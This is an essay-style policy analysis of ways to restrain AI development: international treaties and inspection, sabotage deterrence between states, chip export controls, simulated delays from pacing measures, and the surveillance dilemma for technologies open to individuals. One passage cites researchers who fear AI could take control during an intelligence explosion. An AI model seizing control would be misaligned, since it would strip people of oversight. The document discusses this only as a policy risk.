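The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though not very optimistic about either. It points out that concentrated chip production gives governments unusual leverage, and that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Both could help bring about a treaty, but they don't remove the conflict that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack.

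Military data centres would be the hardest to monitor. The draft treaty gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and relies more on automatic measurements there. That might make it acceptable to generals, but a government planning to cheat would probably do so at such a site.

There is also a serious objection on grounds of liberty, because officials would keep track of scientists who had broken no law and could punish them for publishing an idea about mathematics or software. American courts have never settled whether the government can treat privately produced information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

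Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development is the greater threat to freedom, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They would limit the new powers to narrow purposes and place them under international control. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is decades away, people would bear the restrictions even though there might have been time for gentler measures.

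A halt would also delay medicines and other benefits, an objection More raised to relinquishment. Leicht calls it a blunder to stop AI and resume later from a worse position. He prefers pacing because governments could speed up or slow down as conditions changed. His criticism applies most clearly to a pause by one country. Under a treaty everyone would wait, so the main loss would be the delay, unless secret projects had continued.

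### Sabotage as a deterrent

States might restrain one another without a treaty by threatening sabotage, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that such threats could work for long. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out this strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with covert interference and move on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if necessary.

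The proposal suits a determined developer, because it does not rely on consent. Whether it deters depends on what the developer expects. Suppose success is worth W, a sabotaged project costs L, rivals notice in time with probability d, and their sabotage then works with probability q. Going ahead does not pay if

d × q ≥ W / (W + L)

If a state would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure, sabotage must have at least a 50 per cent chance of stopping its project to deter it. Rivals with a 70 per cent chance of noticing the project and a 70 per cent chance of then sabotaging it successfully would stop it only 49 per cent of the time, slightly below that threshold. If the gain is four times the loss, the required chance rises to 80 per cent. A state that believes superintelligence would let it dominate the world may value the gain at far more than four times the loss.

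Rivals may well fail to notice a decisive improvement in AI in time. Unlike missiles, which satellites can count, it may be a change in software inside a building that looks the same as before. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Governments could therefore disagree about who was ahead, miss a dangerous project, or attack a harmless one.

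Rendall and colleagues also explain how an AI race could lead to war. Governments might automate military decisions to act faster, which would leave people less time to correct a mistake in a crisis. A secret cyberattack could disable a state's weapons without its knowledge, so both sides would enter a confrontation expecting to win. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate the submarines and mobile missiles that protect a country from a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this. Even if he is right, a government that believed its weapons could be found might fire early.

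Hendrycks and his co-authors try to limit escalation by advising states to make their threats clear and to build data centres far from cities. Distance from cities would reduce the number of people killed in a strike, but the attacked government would still have to decide whether the strike was the start of a larger war. The draft treaty has an advantage here because its members would agree beforehand on what justifies an attack and promise not to retaliate, though a non-member would have made no such promise.

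### Chip controls and the spread of models

A country can contain a rival's AI development without the rival's agreement. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could rent them in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

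*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely. This forecast came within weeks of the rule's start. It assumes that no foreign data centre obtains a licence or evades the rule, so the actual delay may be shorter.

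Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. He argues that this matters more than a research lead of a few months, because compute can increasingly do the work of researchers, and that the United States therefore has room to slow down. He also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies split their country's compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project.

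Efficiency gains also erode the advantage of having more compute. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a laboratory with a ninth of its rival's compute could train in two years what the rival can train today. The rival would have advanced further by then, so export controls could preserve its lead, but they would not keep a particular dangerous capability from others for long.

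Limits on compute may slow improvements in efficiency too, because researchers need compute to test new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this effect on AI's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. The result assumes that AI cannot greatly accelerate its own development through software alone. If it can, limits on compute would slow progress less.

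Most estimates put other developers months behind the leading American companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused, and Amodei put the gap at 6 to 12 months in 2026. The best open-weight models now come from China, so these figures also roughly indicate how soon a new capability might become available to everyone. Nobody can recall a model after people have copied it, so for models already in circulation, the draft treaty is meant only to prevent large-scale further training.

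The lag can change because followers learn from the leaders. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and less valuable secrets to steal. That makes restraint by the leader more useful than it would be if each laboratory advanced independently, though it would have less effect on a rival with enough chips and researchers to make its own discoveries.

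### How much time the limits would buy

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have simulated several of the measures that Anthropic adopted or proposed. Lifland uses two milestones in results published on 1 December 2026. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate AI research. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work.

In the simulation, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay.

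Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research would achieve more if it continued for as long as AI was accelerating its own development. It would then delay the first milestone by a median of about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

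A repeated wait delays progress more than a single postponement because it slows the feedback in which each model helps to build the next. But it does not add its full length every time, since researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research r times as fast, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/r) days

With r = 1.5, a 14-day wait causes a delay of a little under 5 days, and six such waits cause a delay of 28 days. This is a simplification, not Lifland's own model, but it shows why the delay can be much shorter than the total time spent waiting. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also imagines six more generations of models and calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Even if each wait caused a full 14-day delay, six would add only 84 days.

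The simulation of the longer wait assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and a new law would probably take longer to come into force. All the figures are medians of wide ranges.

Larsen and Dean expect more from limiting compute. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, also from January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid progress that could follow once AI improves itself) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

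Nobody can yet test these forecasts, because no AI has reached either milestone. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the forecasters' organisation wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, so they have reason to regard short delays as inadequate. The order of the results is easier to believe than the exact figures, because a company that postpones one training run can move its researchers and chips to other work, while a cap on all capabilities research leaves it far fewer ways to continue.

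### Technologies open to individuals

Every limit discussed so far relies on AI needing many specialised chips. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, work that takes sixteen H100 chips today would take less than one in three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try, which is another reason they would rather restrict research.

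Bostrom describes an "easy nukes" scenario in which a nuclear bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery, and Szilard discovers this in 1933. Voluntary restraint, secrecy and control of materials all fail in this scenario. Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, and each explanation spreads the secret. If the government closes physics departments, displaced students will try to guess the reason, and some will succeed. Banning the materials would require officials to search homes for glass and batteries.

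Bostrom concludes that a general defence against such discoveries would require preventive policing, by which he means surveillance and interception good enough to make it almost impossible for anyone to carry out a forbidden act. It would have to cover the whole world in real time and, in some cases, exist before the discovery, since the first misuse could come soon afterwards. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

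For some technologies, narrower measures might be enough. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so people would not need their own machines. Similarly, the draft AI treaty might require owners of small clusters to move their chips to a supervised data centre and use them remotely. Such rules monitor a service or a workplace instead of everyone's private life, but they work only while the technology needs something a supplier can withhold.

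Universal surveillance would flag many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people intend to use a weapon of mass destruction, and a monitoring system identifies all of them while flagging only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 8,000 for every would-be attacker. Police would have to investigate them quickly, and a government that feared losing a city would be tempted to detain them before investigating.

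Deliberate abuse could be worse. Officials able to watch everyone for signs of bomb-making could also watch journalists, judges and political opponents, and could justify secrecy by saying that disclosure would help terrorists. Courts and elections might restrain them at first, but a government that wanted to escape those restraints could use the same surveillance to find its opponents before they organised.
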